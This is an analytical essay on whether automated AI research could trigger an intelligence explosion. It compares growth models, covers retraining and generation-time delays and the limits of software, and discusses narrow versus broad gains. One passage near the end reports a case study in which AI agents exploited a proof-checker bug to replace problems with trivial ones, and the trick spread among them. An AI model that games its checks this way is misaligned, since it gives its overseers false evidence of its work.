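They could also use better software to train an equally good model sooner. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, estimates how much extra software progress this would take. In its rough median estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles if no retraining is needed. With retraining, the company uses a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20 percent more software progress. In a very aggressive scenario, retraining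 raises the number of software doublings needed from one to two.

The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also modelled a company whose software already improves about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before capability becomes infinite, which represents progress so fast that something outside the model would have to stop it.

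| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | With a first run of 30 days | With a first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining more than triples the length of the process. Forethought therefore thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get much shorter beforehand, or companies find large improvements that don't need a new run.

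All these estimates assume that runs can keep getting shorter. But some calculations in a run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips shortens the run only up to a point. Forethought acknowledges that the delay could be much greater if developers can't split the work across enough chips.

The other way to save time is to keep the same pretrained model and improve it repeatedly through post-training. Improving the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and ways of running the model, can help within hours or days. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects these very short loops to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes, because the scaffold accounts for only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Post-training changes the model itself, so it should go further, but its returns probably diminish as long as the pretrained model stays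 the same.

### Why the length of a round matters so much

The law of progress has no generation time, so every improvement helps with research as soon as somebody makes it. That is why, under this law, software reaches infinity on a definite date when *r* stays above 1.

Real feedback comes in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they can last for months.

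Two hypothetical companies start with software at a level of 1. The first takes three months for every round, but its improvements keep getting bigger. Its software improves 2-fold in the first round, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. The second company adds 1 to its software's level each round, but every round takes half as long as the last.

| Round | First company: finished after | Software | Second company: finished after | Software |
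|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 2 | 3 months | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 | 4.5 months | 3 |
| 3 | 9 months | 128 | 5.25 months | 4 |
| 4 | 12 months | 32,768 | 5.63 months | 5 |
| 10 | 30 months | about 10<sup>308</sup> | 5.99 months | 11 |

The first company's software grows much faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. The second company's rounds add up to:

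$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 6\ \text{months}$$

If infinitely many rounds fit into six months, even small, equal improvements take the software to infinity. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument works the same way. If researchers who run on computers take two years to double the speed of computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

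Ord proves that a vertical rise like this happens exactly when the improvements add up to infinity and the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time. Rounds can shrink towards zero too slowly to meet the second condition. If the *n*th round lasts 3/*n* months, the first four rounds take 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, and the total eventually exceeds any fixed period. After two rounds, an observer couldn't tell this company from the one whose rounds halve.

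No real company could keep halving the length of its rounds for long, because the tenth would take about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds. Ord therefore thinks a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never vertical.

#### What three-month rounds do to the earlier forecast

In the faster of the two cases above (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), software became 512 times as efficient in 17 months. The third doubling already took less than three months. By the end, efficiency was improving about 14-fold in three months, so a model that took three months to train would have been badly out of date by the time it was finished.

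To see how much this matters, suppose the automated workforce stays the same throughout each round and benefits from all the new software at the end. The other assumptions don't change.

| Generation time | Time to reach 512-fold | Software after 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | infinite |
| 1 month | 21 months | 112-fold |
| 3 months | 27 months | 25-fold |
| 6 months | 36 months | 11-fold |

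Three-month rounds add a ten-month delay, and the projected improvement is no longer infinite. The delay would be somewhat longer if each new model contained only the software available when its training began. But even six-month rounds allow a 512-fold improvement in three years, so long rounds alone would not slow this explosion to the pace of ordinary progress.

#### When rounds can't get any shorter

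Rounds will probably get shorter at first and then reach some minimum length. Suppose a company's first round takes 13 weeks, each round takes half as long as the last until rounds last one week, and every round makes the software 20 percent better. The company completes four rounds in the first 24 weeks and 27 more by the end of the year. Its software is then about 285 times as good as at the start, compared with about twice as good if every round had taken 13 weeks. In the second year, the growth rate no longer rises, but it is high enough to improve the software another 13,000-fold.

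Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would be exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the rounds, become exponential again at the speed of machines, and finally level off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

His results also make an explosion harder to recognise from the outside. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, many people would conclude that a vertical rise was coming, but growth rates can keep increasing forever without one. Measuring *r* over a short period can't show whether one is coming either, because that depends on how *r* and the generation time change later. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable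 answers. A company should find generation time much easier to measure than *r*, since it knows when each run began and ended.

### How far software could still improve

However long the rounds take, improvement has to stop somewhere. Some limits, such as the theoretical top speed of a chip, are close and easy to calculate. Nobody knows how to calculate the limit for learning, where the possible gains may be enormous.

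Davidson and Houlden make the most detailed attempt. They ask how much better software could get after AI has taken over all AI research, and begin with a comparison to people:

1. They assume that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
2. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations.
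3. Human learning is then 10,000 times as efficient. To allow for uncertainty, they widen this to between 100 and a million times.

Next they estimate how far human learning itself is from the best possible.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 |
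| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| The best features of different human brains in one system | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between about 7,000 and 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden consider the upper end extremely high and suspect that some gains appear in more than one row, so they reduce it to 10 billion. Combined with the gap between AI and human learning, the total is between a million and 10<sup>16</sup>, or 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

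#### How much to trust the estimate

The comparison with people is the better half of the argument, because human brains exist and do learn from far less data than language models. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the figure for the AI system is a guess about a model that nobody has trained. People also don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain's structure over millions of years, and counting only 30 years of learning leaves all of that out. (The human genome holds only about six billion bits, though, which is far too little to specify a hundred trillion connections one by one.)

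There is also no proof that chips could use the brain's methods. Chips and brains have different strengths, and the brain's structure evolved together with its hardware.

The second half is mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. The largest factor, for more training data, comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling rule to the brain. The rule is about 20 pieces of data per parameter, while a brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections and gets only 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. But nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, and one piece per second is an arbitrary choice. The eyes alone take in far more, although much of it is repetitive.

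History offers little support either. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold in three years, for the training efficiency of GPT-2, and even their lower limit is 10,000 times that gain. They also cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

The estimate also covers only how much better a model can get with the same training compute. There is probably much less room to achieve the same capability with less compute. For example, it is surely impossible to train a general AI with the computing power that GPT-4 needed to produce one token. So a company could not count on increasing the number of its automated researchers by 16 orders of magnitude. Beyond some point, the gains would have to come from making those researchers better.

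Finally, AI might stop improving well before it reaches the limits of all possible software, and Ord lists several reasons. Even the best neural network may be far worse than some other design that the same chips could run. The available training data may lack what a system needs in many fields. The first automated researchers may have weaknesses that they pass on to their successors and can't repair. Two companies that start from different systems could therefore end up at different levels.

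### How improvement slows before it stops

Knowing the limit on software improvement doesn't help much in predicting how fast progress will be far below it. Suppose software could become at most a million times better, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of that maximum it has reached, as in the S-shaped curve often used to describe growing populations. Almost all of the slowdown then comes in the last few doublings. When software is 10,000 times better, it has reached 1 percent of the maximum, and its growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent.

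Progress could also slow much earlier. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when software is about 70 times better than at the start. Progress is by then only about 15 percent faster than at the start, and it slows from there, although software can still improve by another nine orders of magnitude.

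So how high the ceiling is may matter less than how early *r* begins to fall. Davidson and Houlden admit that their assumption of a straight-line decline could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might drop sharply early on if most of the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

Some measures of progress can even reach infinity after a small improvement. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, its time horizon would be infinite, even though its reliability had only risen from, say, 99 to 100 percent. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do the same tasks with a fraction of the computing power.

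## Combine the estimates into a speed

To predict how many months or years superintelligence would take, we have to combine all of these estimates. Even with high returns to research, progress will be slow if each round takes years, and a fast start will soon fade if the returns are low. Some models test whether AI progress already sustains itself. Others assume full automation and calculate what would happen next.

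### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the product of the three is the strength of the loop:

$$\text{loop strength} = r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C$$

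- *r* is the returns to research effort, as before.
- *ε*<sub>R</sub> is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- *ε*<sub>C</sub> is the number of points that models gain when algorithmic efficiency, *A*, grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

If the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing, progress still keeps speeding up when the loop strength is above 1, but slows down when it is below 1.

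Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, their estimate from past trends. They set *ε*<sub>C</sub> to about 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against training compute. Nobody has measured *ε*<sub>R</sub>, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if one more ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

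The observed fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. At that strength, AI would offset a little over half of the slowdown from harder research. With β at 1 and no growth in staff or chips, each doubling of *A* would take 1.36 times as long as the last, compared with twice as long without help from AI.

A loop strength of 0.56 is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The company is still adding people and chips, and AI makes both more useful. A loop below the threshold can make progress much faster, but it can't keep accelerating progress on its own.

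#### Why both numbers are loose

The threshold would be lower if *A* has grown faster than threefold a year. But the estimate of *r* comes mostly from the period before companies ran large numbers of coding agents. If research effort now grows faster than threefold a year while *A* doesn't, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is higher. The threshold is also higher if some better algorithms help only in larger training runs, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would then gain fewer points from them.

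The calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which better software makes finished models cheaper to run, so companies can run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the total over the threshold even if the main loop falls short. They suspect the second loop is weak now, because extra spending on agents in the NanoGPT speedrun soon stopped helping.

The 9 percent figure combines data from two models. Staff reported the fourfold uplift in their work at the time of Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is for Opus 4.8. The staff estimate also covers only labour. If labour supplies half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4 percent instead of 9.

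An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI doubled the staff's productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. Each of the last four points then added 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

A company's accounts would give another estimate of *ε*<sub>R</sub>. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by how many extra copies one ECI point is worth. From older data, they estimate that one point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies. At 30 percent, a company would reach the threshold by spending about half of its research budget on running AI systems. At 15 percent, even the whole budget would barely be enough. These values combine two studies with different tasks and models, so they are weak evidence. But they suggest that the loop may not sustain itself until AI does most of the research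 labour.

### From full automation to months

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of how AI could speed up its own development. It covered growth in spending on compute, hardware research and the period when AI does only part of the work. Davidson and Houlden later left these out to look more closely at software progress after full automation.

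In their scenario, a company has just replaced each researcher with the 30 copies described earlier, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It has a fixed stock of chips and never pauses to let people catch up. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, so a shortage of chips slows research but never puts a ceiling on its speed. They draw the inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
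| Speed of software progress at the start, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Loop strength at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the number of AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden use the letter *r* for the loop strength, and their median estimate is 1.2. In the notation used here, that is an *r* of 2.4 multiplied by labour's share of research effort, which they set at one half. An *r* of 2.4 is higher than most estimates from historical data, mainly because Davidson and Houlden count gains in capability as extra software progress.

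The evidence for the starting speed is mostly expert opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers expected such a workforce to speed up AI progress 2 to 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden convert to about 10 times for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the combined estimate was 28 times. In another set of interviews, researchers said they would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of their compute, which leads to an estimate of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 times to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

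#### The simulation

Each run of the simulation goes as follows:

1. Draw a value for every input.
2. Divide three months, the assumed recent doubling time of software, by the starting speed. At the median, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days.
3. Work out the next doubling time from the loop strength, *s*, and the elasticity in the third row of the table, *p*. The last doubling time is multiplied by 2<sup>*p*(1/*s* − 1)</sup>. At the median, this makes the second doubling about 3 percent shorter than the first.
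4. Lower the loop strength by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.
5. Repeat from step 3 until software reaches its limits.

Software in this model includes data and post-training. The model also uses an unusual unit, counting an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers. That is why software doubles every three months in this model, while most estimates of *A* have software doubling more slowly.

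Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress and chips the other half. Matching three years of total progress with software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. The table shows how long these doublings take with every input at its median.

| Total AI progress at the recent pace | Doublings of software | Time, if the limits are 44 doublings away | Time, if they are 88 doublings away |
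|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 5.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 3 years | 24 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 years | 48 | never | 26 months |

The table has two columns because Davidson and Houlden convert 11 years into 44 doublings, at four a year, although their other assumptions imply eight a year. The choice makes little difference at first but a great deal later. Even with the more distant limits, the first three years' worth of progress takes 7 months and the next three years' worth takes 19. So in the median case, progress speeds up greatly and then slows, and the time to superintelligence depends heavily on how much progress is needed to reach it.

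For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### What the 60 percent refers to

In 57 percent of the simulations (Davidson and Houlden round this to about 60 percent), software alone produced at least three years of total AI progress within one year. In 41 percent, it did so within four months. It produced ten years of progress within one year in 18 percent of the simulations and within four months in 12 percent.

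The 60 percent applies only once a company has the automated workforce in the scenario. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion this decade, or of superintelligence within a year of general AI. Progress also doesn't have to accelerate after the start. Six years of software progress in one year is an average of six times the recent pace, so a company that began at eight times the recent pace and never got faster would finish in nine months.

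The starting speed therefore explains most of the headline result. With the range that Davidson and Houlden chose, the chance of starting at more than six times the recent pace is 60 percent. This is close to the headline figure partly by luck, because some slow starts reach the threshold through a strong loop, some fast starts miss it because of a weak one, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters more for the faster results. Three years of progress in four months would need 18 times the recent pace. Only 21 percent of the simulations start that fast, but about twice as many achieve that result.

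Changing one input at a time gives similar results. With the limits 44 doublings away, three years of progress takes 10 months. A starting speed of 2 lengthens that to 40 months, and a starting speed of 32 shortens it to two and a half. A loop strength of 3.6 shortens it to just under three months. At a loop strength of 0.4, the company makes only about one year of progress in the first year and, in practice, never reaches three years' worth. The elasticity *p* matters much less, since varying it across its whole range only changes the time to between 9 and 12 months. The distance to the limits has more effect on whether ten years of progress is possible.

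So the starting speed deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about *r*. It is also hard to estimate before full automation. At σ = 0.5, scarce experiments would limit the starting speed to about 2, the bottom of the range.

Software progress may already have sped up part of the way to the starting speed. If progress at Anthropic was about three times as fast as before by October 2026, as the rough calculation from METR's figures suggested, reaching eight times would require a further speedup of only about 2.7 times. Full automation might then feel less sudden than the model implies, although progress would be just as fast.

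Davidson and Houlden also tested more realistic versions. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the results. When AI's contribution grew gradually over five years, the chance of three years of progress in one year rose slightly, to 59 percent, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent. But they also gave that version a stronger loop and more distant limits, so the increases aren't evidence that a gradual start makes the explosion bigger.

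### Chips, factories and revenue

In practice, computing power would not stay fixed. If it kept growing at the old pace, it would add about half a year of progress to each year, before counting any benefit to experiments. AI could also help companies design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies explosions by the feedback loops they need. A software explosion needs only better software. A chip-technology explosion (Forethought's "AI-technology" explosion) also needs AI to improve chip technology. A chip-production explosion (Forethought's "full-stack" explosion) needs both of these and also needs AI to expand chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each round takes a training run. The chip-production loop has the longest, because it requires new factories.

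The slower loops seem more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could on its own keep progress accelerating at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements, but there are good reasons for the order. Returns to hardware research have been around 5 or more, and a second factory can double production without any new ideas.

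The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. If machines could do all production work, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

#### How weak loops add up

Research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output can pay for more research everywhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for combining these loops: growth accelerates if together they are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

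Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 percent improvement in software increases monthly software progress by 0.8 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips adds another 0.3 percent. Suppose the same is true for chips, with the roles reversed. Either sector would slow down if it improved alone, because 0.8 is below 1. If both improve together, the two effects add up to 1.1, which is above 1, so both accelerate.

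In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is better read as a sign that progress would become extremely fast within several years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. That may not happen, since the remaining tasks could be the hardest to automate.

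A feedback loop could form through money sooner than through new factories. Better models bring in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data to improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run through one company's budget, without any visible effect on the economy. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

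However, investors have funded most of that expansion based on their expectations more than on revenue, and those expectations can change quickly. AI has so far had little visible effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over three years. Local opposition has also contributed to the cancellation of data centres worth $85 billion in the last three years.

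If software progress fades before superintelligence, these slower loops could restart it. Reaching superintelligence would then take years, because the company would have to wait for construction.

### Delays, losses and other companies

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives nearly the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues, but pays more attention to how improvements reach the next AI system. Only some improvements get through testing, integration and training. A loop strength that would be 1.5 without losses falls to 0.9 if 60 percent of the gains get through. A company could therefore cross the threshold by fixing its review process, without improving its models.

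The delay before improvements return also limits how fast they can build on each other. With a loop strength of 1.5 and a six-month delay, an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does. To go faster, it would have to shorten the delay or strengthen the loop.

Burtsev also shows why fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company can go faster by buying chips and hiring people without making the loop any stronger. And a loop that has only just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. A better test is whether each improvement contributes more to its successor than the previous improvement did.

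The most useful addition applies the arithmetic for software and chips to several companies. Two companies with a loop strength of 0.8 would each slow down alone, but if each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, both accelerate. Measurements at one company could miss this. In one of Burtsev's invented scenarios, an open network of companies takes 2.8 years to get from general AI to superintelligence and more secretive companies take 6.1, even though the open network puts in 20 percent less research effort.

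In another set of scenarios, Burtsev varies only the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, general AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback, general AI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. That shortens the wait for general AI about fivefold and the gap between general AI and superintelligence about 160-fold. Burtsev chose the positions of general AI and superintelligence by hand, and no data determine the strength of the feedback, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show how two people could nearly agree on when general AI will arrive and still disagree widely about how soon superintelligence will follow.

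### The models side by side

| Model | Main assumption | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Recent trends reveal the strength of each link in the loop | One ECI point adds about 9 percent to research effort, and the threshold is 15 percent | The 9 percent rests on staff estimates of their own productivity |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips | About a 60 percent chance of three years of progress within one year | The starting speed is mostly expert opinion |
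| Tadepalli | AI must learn new research tasks and also become more efficient at them | Progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulations | The length of a task stands for its difficulty |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software, hardware and the economy all speed each other up | Infinite growth within six years in one simulation | AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough |
| Burtsev | Gains return after a delay, and some get lost | A gap between general AI and superintelligence of under six months to 72 years | No data determine the strength of the feedback |

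The results differ less than they seem to, because the models cover different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues may be right that the loop doesn't sustain itself today, and Davidson and Houlden may also be right that it would after full automation.

A few months to about three years seems a reasonable estimate of how long the first three years' worth of progress would take after full automation. A time near the lower end would require a very fast start or a strong feedback loop, while the upper end fits a start at only twice the recent pace. If the feedback loop is weak as well, software alone may never produce that much progress, and further gains would depend on new chips. None of these models can be used to determine whether three years' worth of progress would be enough for superintelligence.

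### Common errors

Full automation may not be enough to make progress accelerate. Even Davidson and Houlden give a roughly 40 percent chance that progress would slow down after the initial jump.

Another error is to hold the elasticities constant. If the loop strength stayed at 1.2 in the median case, the calculation would give infinite software progress after 11 months. In the model, the strength falls as software improves, and 11 months bring little more than three years of progress. The same error can also make people underestimate the speed. If each ECI point adds 9 percent to research effort today, the next ten points won't necessarily add only 9 percent each.

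A forecaster can also easily count the same limit twice. Davidson and Houlden's loop strength of 1.2 already allows for labour being only half of research effort. Someone who mistook it for *r* and halved it again would get 0.6. They would then forecast that progress slows, with each doubling of software taking 15 percent longer than the last, when the correct reading is that it accelerates, with each doubling taking 3 percent less time.

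The same mistake is possible with the starting speed. When researchers say that automation would make software progress ten times as fast, they have presumably accounted for the shortage of chips. Taking the square root to account for it again would reduce the figure to about three. Davidson and Houlden also included training time in their starting speed, so adding a three-month wait to the first round would count that delay twice. Training delays in later rounds need to be considered separately, because training takes up a larger share of each round as everything else gets faster.

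## Judge whether faster AI research leads to superiority in every field

The growth models measure better software mostly by how much it helps with AI research. So even if a model gets the speed exactly right, it predicts a system that is extremely good at improving AI. A superintelligence would also have to outperform the best chemists, lawyers and managers. The last of the six claims is that the gains would reach those fields too, which the models mostly assume.

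### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop strength depends only on the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad ones useful in the wider economy. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in software, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. With *s* for the percentage change in the gain when algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises by one percent, the condition in the notation used here is:

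$$\text{loop strength} + \frac{s}{\beta} > 1$$

If *s* is zero, narrow and broad capabilities accelerate together. If *s* is negative, software progress can speed up while progress in other fields slows down. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, β is 1 and *s* is −0.3. Each doubling of *A* then makes software progress 2<sup>0.2</sup> = 1.15 times as fast, but broad progress only 2<sup>−0.1</sup> = 0.93 times as fast. After ten doublings of *A*, software is improving four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are improving half as fast.

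Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that *s* is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence about superiority in every field, because the index mostly covers tasks that people have found a way to score. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration could still cover a lot, including mathematics, most programming and parts of chemistry that researchers can do on a computer.

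### Why gains could stay narrow

One reason is slow feedback. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI system might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but somebody still has to test it. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to skip the experiment.

How much this matters depends on how many results a system needs to become good at a field. Suppose a model would need the outcomes of 10,000 cases to surpass the best specialists in some branch of medicine, and hospitals produce 500 suitable cases a year. Collecting enough cases would take 20 years. If automated researchers found a way to learn from a hundredth as many examples, 100 cases would be enough, and collecting them would take about ten weeks. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how progress in AI research could lead to progress in almost every field.

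Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is possible. A system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning while people use them. But they suspect that research agents will be worse at finding such breakthroughs than at making the smaller improvements that show up on benchmarks.

Many fields also lack a clear measure of success. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof, but it is much harder to define a correct reorganisation of a hospital. People can judge such work for now, though slowly, and they will find it harder once the proposals are better than any they could produce themselves. Measuring success by broad goals such as scientific progress avoids some of these problems, but success is then so rare that the system gets little to learn from.

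Even automatic marking can be cheated. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If this can happen in mathematics, developers should expect worse in fields where the measure of success only roughly matches what they want.

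Finally, some knowledge comes only from practice. An experienced surgeon or negotiator knows things that no textbook contains, so a model can't learn them by reading. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, takes this further with what he calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and he thinks computation alone can't discover fundamentally new ones. To illustrate, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as now, but with only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

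That seems right for a model that can only read. But people before Newton had the same concepts, and their successors reached general relativity through generations of observation and experiment. An AI system with access to instruments might do the same. The barrier would then slow progress to the speed of experiments, which is the problem of slow feedback again, but wouldn't cap it permanently.

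### What AI could and could not do by late 2026

The most impressive results of 2026 come from fields with quick and reliable checks. Genewein and colleagues list several:

- OpenAI reported a proof about the equations of fluid motion (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of these are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
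- AI moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
- An OpenAI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them.

The medical example on the same list is more modest. Groups of agents propose new uses for existing drugs and rank each other's proposals in a tournament. This may prove valuable, but a high rank doesn't show that a drug works for the proposed use.

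Even on computers, the models are weak at some tasks, such as research debugging and operating a computer by sight. So the line between what they do well and what they do poorly doesn't simply separate digital work from physical work.

Some evidence suggests that training on tasks a program can check also helps with other tasks. In Anthropic's test, the newer Claude model improved on more of the researchers' poor decisions about research direction than the older one did, even though no program can grade such decisions. Genewein and colleagues say that newer models have improved somewhat in areas such as avoiding made-up facts and handling uncertainty. The models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

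None of this shows that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because newer models may also have had more pretraining, better data, and extra training on weaknesses that people had complained about. A company could test this by giving a copy of a pretrained model extra training in mathematics and programming only, then asking experts to compare it with the original on legal advice or the design of laboratory experiments, without telling them which is which. Repeating the test with increasing amounts of extra training would show whether the benefit to other fields continues or fades, which is roughly what *s* measures. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports at most partial carry-over.

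### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the whole idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote in his own summary that "intelligence is situational" (quoted in Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and much of what we call human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. A better brain by itself would therefore achieve little. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising along with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

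He also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems, so he concluded that every intelligence must be specialised, as a human's is for being human and an octopus's is for being an octopus.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem covers all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern to find. The real world does have patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. His example is a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. A second method, Laplace's rule, learns from experience:

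$$\text{chance of heads next} = \frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{flips so far} + 2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151/227, or about two thirds. Within a few hundred flips it does nearly as well as the first method on the 73 percent coin, and it does just as well on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third, while a person soon predicts every flip. None of the three is completely general, but each works in more environments than the one before. In the same sense, an AI system more general than a person would work in more environments than a person does.

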